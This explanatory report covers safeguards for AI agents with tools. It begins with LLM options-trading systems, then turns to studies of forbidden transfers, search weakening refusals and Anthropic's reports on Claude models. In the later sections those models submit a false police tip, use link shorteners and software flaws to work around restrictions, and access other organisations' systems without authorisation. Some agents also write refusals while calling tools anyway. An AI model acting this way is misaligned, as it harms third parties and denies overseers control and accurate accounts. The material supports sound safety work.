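Trading systems seldom check market data against a second source. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined 26 systems that let language models trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price, and found none that documented such a check. The survey relies on public code and documents, so it could miss private safeguards.

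### Limits enforced outside the model

A position limit restricts the damage even when nobody has noticed that the data are false. A harness could reject any order that would take the total value of an agent's positions, including short positions, above 100 per cent of its account. This rule would have prevented the procedural agent in TradeTrap from building up positions averaging more than six times its account. A separate limit of 20 per cent per stock would have stopped the adaptive agent well before its holding in one stock reached 63 per cent.

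Software that enforces a limit on an agent's holdings has to use the broker's record. If it uses a false report that the agent owns nothing, it will keep approving purchases. A limit written in the prompt has the same weakness, because the model can follow it correctly and still apply it to the wrong holdings.

Instructions can work when the information is correct. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30 per cent of its account in cash when markets were uncertain or falling. The instruction reduced the average share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points and the maximum drawdown by 9.4 points, over six pairs of runs. Barton and colleagues had less success telling agents to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange would close their position to cover its losses. The agents stated this distance in 45.0 per cent of the turns in which they opened a position, but chose positions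 of the same size. The exchange closed 5.8 per cent of the positions for which they had stated the distance and 1.2 per cent of the others. Barton and colleagues suggest that the agents tended to state the distance when they were already planning a risky trade.

In Vibe-Trading, the model can propose an order but cannot send it. The user sets limits on what the agent may trade, order size, total exposure, borrowing and daily activity, and the model's analysis cannot raise them, however convincing it is. The software checks every order against those limits and any instruction to stop trading.

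Many trading systems have no limits enforced outside the model. Of the 22 options-trading systems in Wang and Saxena's survey that could place orders, only 10 enforced such a limit. In their study of academic designs, they also examined the released code of seven systems and found that none had a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. One system's paper described a stop-loss and a separate agent for managing risk, but its code contained neither. These releases could not send real orders, so anyone who connects one to a broker has to add the limits.

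Tighter limits usually reduce return as well as risk. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) varied the limits on how large a position a trading program could hold and how much it could trade. The program followed fixed rules and used no language model. The table gives averages, in per cent, over three runs in an artificial market.

| Largest position allowed | Total return | Maximum drawdown |
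|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.3 | 1.8 |
| 35 | 42.3 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 45.9 | 2.6 |

Xue then compared the 35 per cent limit with no limit in 120 artificial markets that differed in volatility and trend. The limit lowered the return by 4.5 percentage points on average and reduced the maximum drawdown by 1.5 points. With real prices for the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether from 2021 to 2026, the program with the limit did better on both measures, but over the last two years of that period the program without it did better on both. None of these tests included false holdings, so they show how a limit affects ordinary trading but not how much loss it would prevent when the records are wrong.

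Wang and Saxena's market simulation tested safeguards against false news and sudden price falls. One safeguard capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3 per cent. In a crash that began outside the agents, 400 agents using DeepSeek's measured behaviour deepened the fall from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent without this safeguard, but the fall was only 9.2 per cent with it. The safeguard was less effective against the false headline, because agents could sell before they had lost anything, and 6 per cent of those runs still crashed. A second safeguard stopped all new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, without waiting for a model to decide. It reduced the average fall after the headline from about 9.6 to 1.1 per cent. In calm hours, it also stopped the 400 DeepSeek-based agents unnecessarily, 0.6 times on average.

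Automatic selling can help a single account but harm a market. Barton and colleagues estimate that orders to sell automatically after a fixed loss or gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, with about 60 per cent of that improvement coming from avoiding the largest losses. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, hundreds of agents that sold after a 3 per cent loss pushed one another into selling, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. A limit that stops an agent from trading avoids this chain of sales but leaves the agent holding its existing position.

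The safeguard can also fail. Over one 48-hour period, Barton and colleagues' agents opened 35 positions, and a software error left 24 of them without protective orders. Barton and colleagues recommend placing the trade and its protective order in a single step, so that an agent cannot open an unprotected position.

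## Harmful actions when an agent is given tools

Position limits protect an account when an agent acts on false records. An agent can also do harm when its information is correct, by carrying out a request it should have refused or by doing more than its user intended. Tools make these mistakes more harmful and may also make them more likely.

### Sentences, actions and their costs

Suppose the shop's agent wrongly concludes that a customer is owed $500. If it can only write text, it recommends the refund and a member of staff may spot the mistake, but if it has a refund tool, it sends the money without needing anyone's approval.

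A prompt-only agent can do the same damage if its harness reads the figure from the reply and pays that amount automatically. Some replies are also harmful in themselves, such as instructions for making a weapon.

Some tools, such as get_stock, are *read-only*, meaning they change nothing in the shop. Many others can both read and act. For example, a web browser that can open a page can usually also submit the forms on it.

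The usual measure of risk is the probability of a mistake multiplied by its cost. If one refund in 100 is wrong and each wrong one costs $500, the average loss is $5 per refund. Whether anyone can undo the mistake is a separate matter. Suppose the shop notices 80 per cent of wrong refunds in time to cancel them for $10 each. The average loss falls to

0.01 × (0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $500) = $1.08

An email that gives a customer's address to a stranger might be as likely and as harmful as a reversible mistake, but the shop can't undo it after noticing it. With a new agent, the shop is also guessing how likely and how harmful mistakes are, and reversible ones let it improve those guesses with little harm.

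### The same requests with and without a transfer tool

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether tools also make violations more likely. They simulated a bank with two rules. No single transfer could exceed $1,000, and nobody could split a larger payment to get around the limit. They gave 250 requests to two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, under three conditions:

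- The model had no tools and could only reply in text.
- The model had a transfer tool, and the software blocked forbidden transfers.
- The model had the same tool, and the software recorded forbidden transfers but let them through.

The table shows how often the models attempted or completed a forbidden transfer when they had tools. The last column shows how often Mistral advised breaking the rules when it had none. All figures are percentages.

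| Kind of request | Llama, with tools | Mistral, with tools | Mistral, advice in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 85 | 76 | 0 |
| Requires arithmetic | 82 | 57 | 18 |
| Claims special authority | 44 | 26 | 2 |
| Describes an emergency | 12 | 18 | 18 |

Yu, Carroll and Bentley report violation rates of up to 85 per cent for models with tools, compared with 0 per cent for models without them. The zero follows from the experiment's design, because a violation is a call to the transfer tool, which models without the tool could not make. The researchers note this too, calling such violations "not applicable by design" in the text-only condition.

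The closest a text-only model can come to making a forbidden tool call is giving advice that breaks the rules. Mistral gave such advice in 18 per cent of emergencies, both with and without tools, although the paper's abstract states that both models complied perfectly. Llama never gave such advice, yet it made forbidden calls in response to every kind of request. This result is the strongest evidence in the experiment because it suggests that a model's refusals in conversation do not predict what it will do with a tool.

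A fairer test would give the text-only model a way to break the rule. The model could write its transfers as text, as the prompt-only agent does with its stock orders, and the harness could record them or carry them out. Any remaining difference would come from the tool.

The paper also reports that Llama attempted violations in 82 per cent of the arithmetic cases but completed them in only 41 per cent, and concludes that blocking hid many of the attempts. But the two figures come from different conditions, and the software blocked nothing in the condition that produced the 41 per cent. The gap may result from using the wrong denominator. Each condition had 50 arithmetic cases, and 41 violations are 82 per cent of 50 but 41 per cent of the 100 cases in both conditions together.

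Both models are old, and the researchers designed the requests as stress tests, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a current agent would break such a rule in ordinary work. Later work supports the narrower finding about refusals. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open-weight models a tool for opening web pages and a set of harmful requests. In 33.6 per cent of the cases where a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal, so anyone reading only the text would have thought it had declined.

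### Refusals when an agent can search

When an agent opens a page, the page enters the model's context and can affect what the model will write, even though nothing on the website changes. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with and without search. Search improved the answers. On questions about Wikipedia articles, it raised a small Llama model's average score from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5.

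It also made the models refuse less often. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests they refused in SafeArena, a set of 250 tasks that includes misinformation, harassment and cybercrime. The safety prompt told the agent to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check its answer afterwards.

| Model | No search | Wikipedia | Web | Web with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
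| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 62 | 67 | 65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82 | 65 | 62 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88 | 63 | 61 | 79 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 | 57 | 57 | 55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75 | 68 | 57 | 73 |

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues conclude that safety prompts fail to prevent the decline. In this table, the prompt restored most of the lost refusals for three models and none for the other two. It was less effective in some of the study's other tests.

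In further experiments, the Llama model refused less often after retrieving a single page, and retrieving more pages had little extra effect. More accurate searching did not make the problem worse. On 250 harmless requests, search did not significantly change the safety of the answers.

Wikipedia access reduced refusals less in larger models. On SafeArena, the refusal rate fell from 82 to 24 per cent for a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters and from 91 to 70 per cent for one with 27 billion.

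An agent can refuse fewer unsafe requests without causing proportionally more harm, because it can answer some of them harmlessly. An agent with access to search, code execution, files and email refused 85 per cent of another set of unsafe requests, compared with 97 per cent for a model without tools. Their average safety scores were almost the same, at 4.91 and 4.95 out of 5 respectively.

Besides changing the agents' access to information, the study also instructed them to search, fetch and summarise. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues suggest that this may have led the models to treat a request as a task to finish instead of something to assess.

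### Why relevant pages can weaken refusals

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) separates the effect of web pages from the effect of the tool. It tested eight open-weight models on 320 harmful requests, using 1,405 real web pages that ranged from warnings against the harmful act to material that supported it. Another model scored each answer from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

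| What the model received | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| A relevant page, placed in the prompt | 2.47 |
| A relevant page, fetched with a tool | 2.66 |
| An irrelevant page, fetched with a tool | 1.72 |

When a tool fetched a relevant page, the share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7 to 47.1 per cent. Putting the page directly in the prompt produced more than three quarters of the increase in the average score. A prompt-only agent whose harness supplies the pages therefore has most of the same weakness.

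Even pages that argued against the harmful act raised the average score, from 1.80 to 2.25. Irrelevant pages did not raise it, so the effect depends on the subject of the page. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a page on the subject leads the model to draw on related knowledge from its training. In the answers they traced, the harmful details were often missing from the page and must have come from the model's weights. When they hid the words specific to the subject, the model refused again. Better search results cannot remove this risk from recalled knowledge, because a result has to be relevant to be useful.

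The tool's additional effect seems to depend on when the model fetches the page. When the model had already fetched the page in an earlier, harmless exchange, the average harm score was 2.44 instead of 2.66. An extra harmless exchange on its own produced about a third of this reduction. One explanation for the effect of timing is that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to act on it.

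Warning pages had a far smaller effect on most closed models. The effect was 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, which already refused most of these requests, but 0.39 and 0.61 points for two Gemini models. The comparison between warnings and other pages is less certain than the one between relevant and irrelevant pages, because the pages differed in length, source and wording as well as in their stance on the act.

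### Unintended actions on real websites

Laboratory tests can give an agent a harmful request and count what it does. Agents have also acted wrongly on ordinary tasks, with nobody asking for anything harmful. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action by Claude models:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
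- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching pages

Some cases involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, on a site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

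Anthropic describes the cases it has found as having minimal real-world impact. In Philadelphia, the harm was small because the tip stayed in the spam records, which the agent did not control. A text-only model could have invented the same tip, but a person would have had to submit it.

Most of the actions were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". An agent in the bank simulation similarly split a forbidden $2,000 transfer into two of $1,000. In both settings, the agent was trying to finish its task, so a filter that checks only for malicious requests would miss these actions.

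More serious cases came from tests of hacking ability, which run without the safeguards on Anthropic's released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A search of about 141,000 test records found three of the incidents but missed the fourth. A later search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

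In another test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. These counts come from very different tasks and do not give a general rate, but they show that an agent can behave well in a very large number of runs and still be unsafe in a particular kind of task.

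*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after the October findings and is also changing its models' training. Cutting off the internet prevents such actions during those tests, even if a model attempts them. However, the tests can no longer show how a model behaves on live websites, where Anthropic's customers use it.

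### Instructions and read-only access

The easiest safeguard to add is a warning in the prompt. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues added a safety warning, a tool description that discouraged unsafe use, or both. On average, these additions reduced the share of harmful requests for which the models called the tool by 14.2 percentage points. With both in place, the models still called it for 6 to 72 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the model.

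Read-only access removes a whole class of mistakes. An agent that can open a police website but cannot submit a form cannot send a false tip. Limiting tools in this way does not stop an agent from writing something harmful, however. Nawal and colleagues measured this by splitting the probability of a harmful answer into two parts:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

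Mistral 7B called the page-opening tool for only 7.8 per cent of harmful requests, but it often answered from memory instead, and 67.2 per cent of its answers were harmful overall. It would look safe in a test that counted only answers following a tool call. Across the seven models, counting answers given without a call raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 11.2 percentage points.

An agent can also break rules by reading. Two of the four kinds of action in Anthropic's October report involved getting around limits on what the agent could fetch. A shop whose agent can only read also still needs someone to place its orders, so it loses much of the benefit of having an agent.

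### Narrow permissions and confirmation

A shop can limit its agent to the powers its task requires, such as issuing refunds of up to $50 on orders from the past month. This caps the loss from a mistake that nobody foresaw.

The limit has to cover the result the shop wants to prevent. Blocking every transfer above $1,000 would still allow two transfers of $1,000, so the software also has to track the total. Similarly, a check on web addresses has to apply to the page the tool finally opens, because a shortened link hides the destination. An agent that tends to work around restrictions will try other tools, so the same limit has to apply to all of them. Narrow permissions also delay legitimate payments, since a customer owed $60 has to wait for staff.

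Confirmation puts a person back between the model's decision and its effect. It is worth its cost when

p × C × d > k

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, C is the loss if it is, d is the chance that the person notices, and k is the cost of asking. Suppose one refund in 100 is wrong, a person catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones, and each check takes $1 of staff time. Checking a $500 refund saves $4.50 on average, but checking a $20 refund saves only 18 cents. The shop should therefore ask for confirmation of large refunds and let small ones through.

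A person who approves 99 correct refunds for every wrong one may stop reading the requests. For the $500 refund, checking costs more than it saves if the person catches fewer than 20 per cent of the wrong ones. The bank experiment and the studies of retrieval did not test confirmation by a person, so they do not show how many mistakes a person would catch. If an action is reversible, a delay can be cheaper than approval. The software could hold each refund for an hour so staff can cancel it, and require approval only for steps that nobody can undo.

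### Checking actions separately

A second program can examine each action before it takes effect. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes such a check, which Anthropic built for its own tests. A classifier checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, alerts a person and ends the task, even if the flag is a false alarm.

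The tests in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* give some idea of how well automatic checks work, although they cover harmful text rather than payments or forms. Nawal and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a small model trained to recognise unsafe content, at three points:

- Checking only the web page, it flagged 39.4 per cent of the pages that most directly supported a harmful act.
- Checking the request and the page together, it stopped 86.1 per cent of harmful combinations and none of 488 harmless ones. Its decisions depended more on the request than on the page.
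- Checking the finished answer, it reduced harmful answers to 5.1 per cent for agents that fetched pages and 3.6 per cent for models without them. It also wrongly flagged 21 to 25 per cent of safe answers.

The false alarms came from safe answers to harmful requests, so the false-alarm rate may be lower in ordinary work. The second check shows why the program needs the request as well as the material. A shop's $500 refund may be correct for one customer and wrong for another, and a program given only the amount cannot distinguish the two cases.
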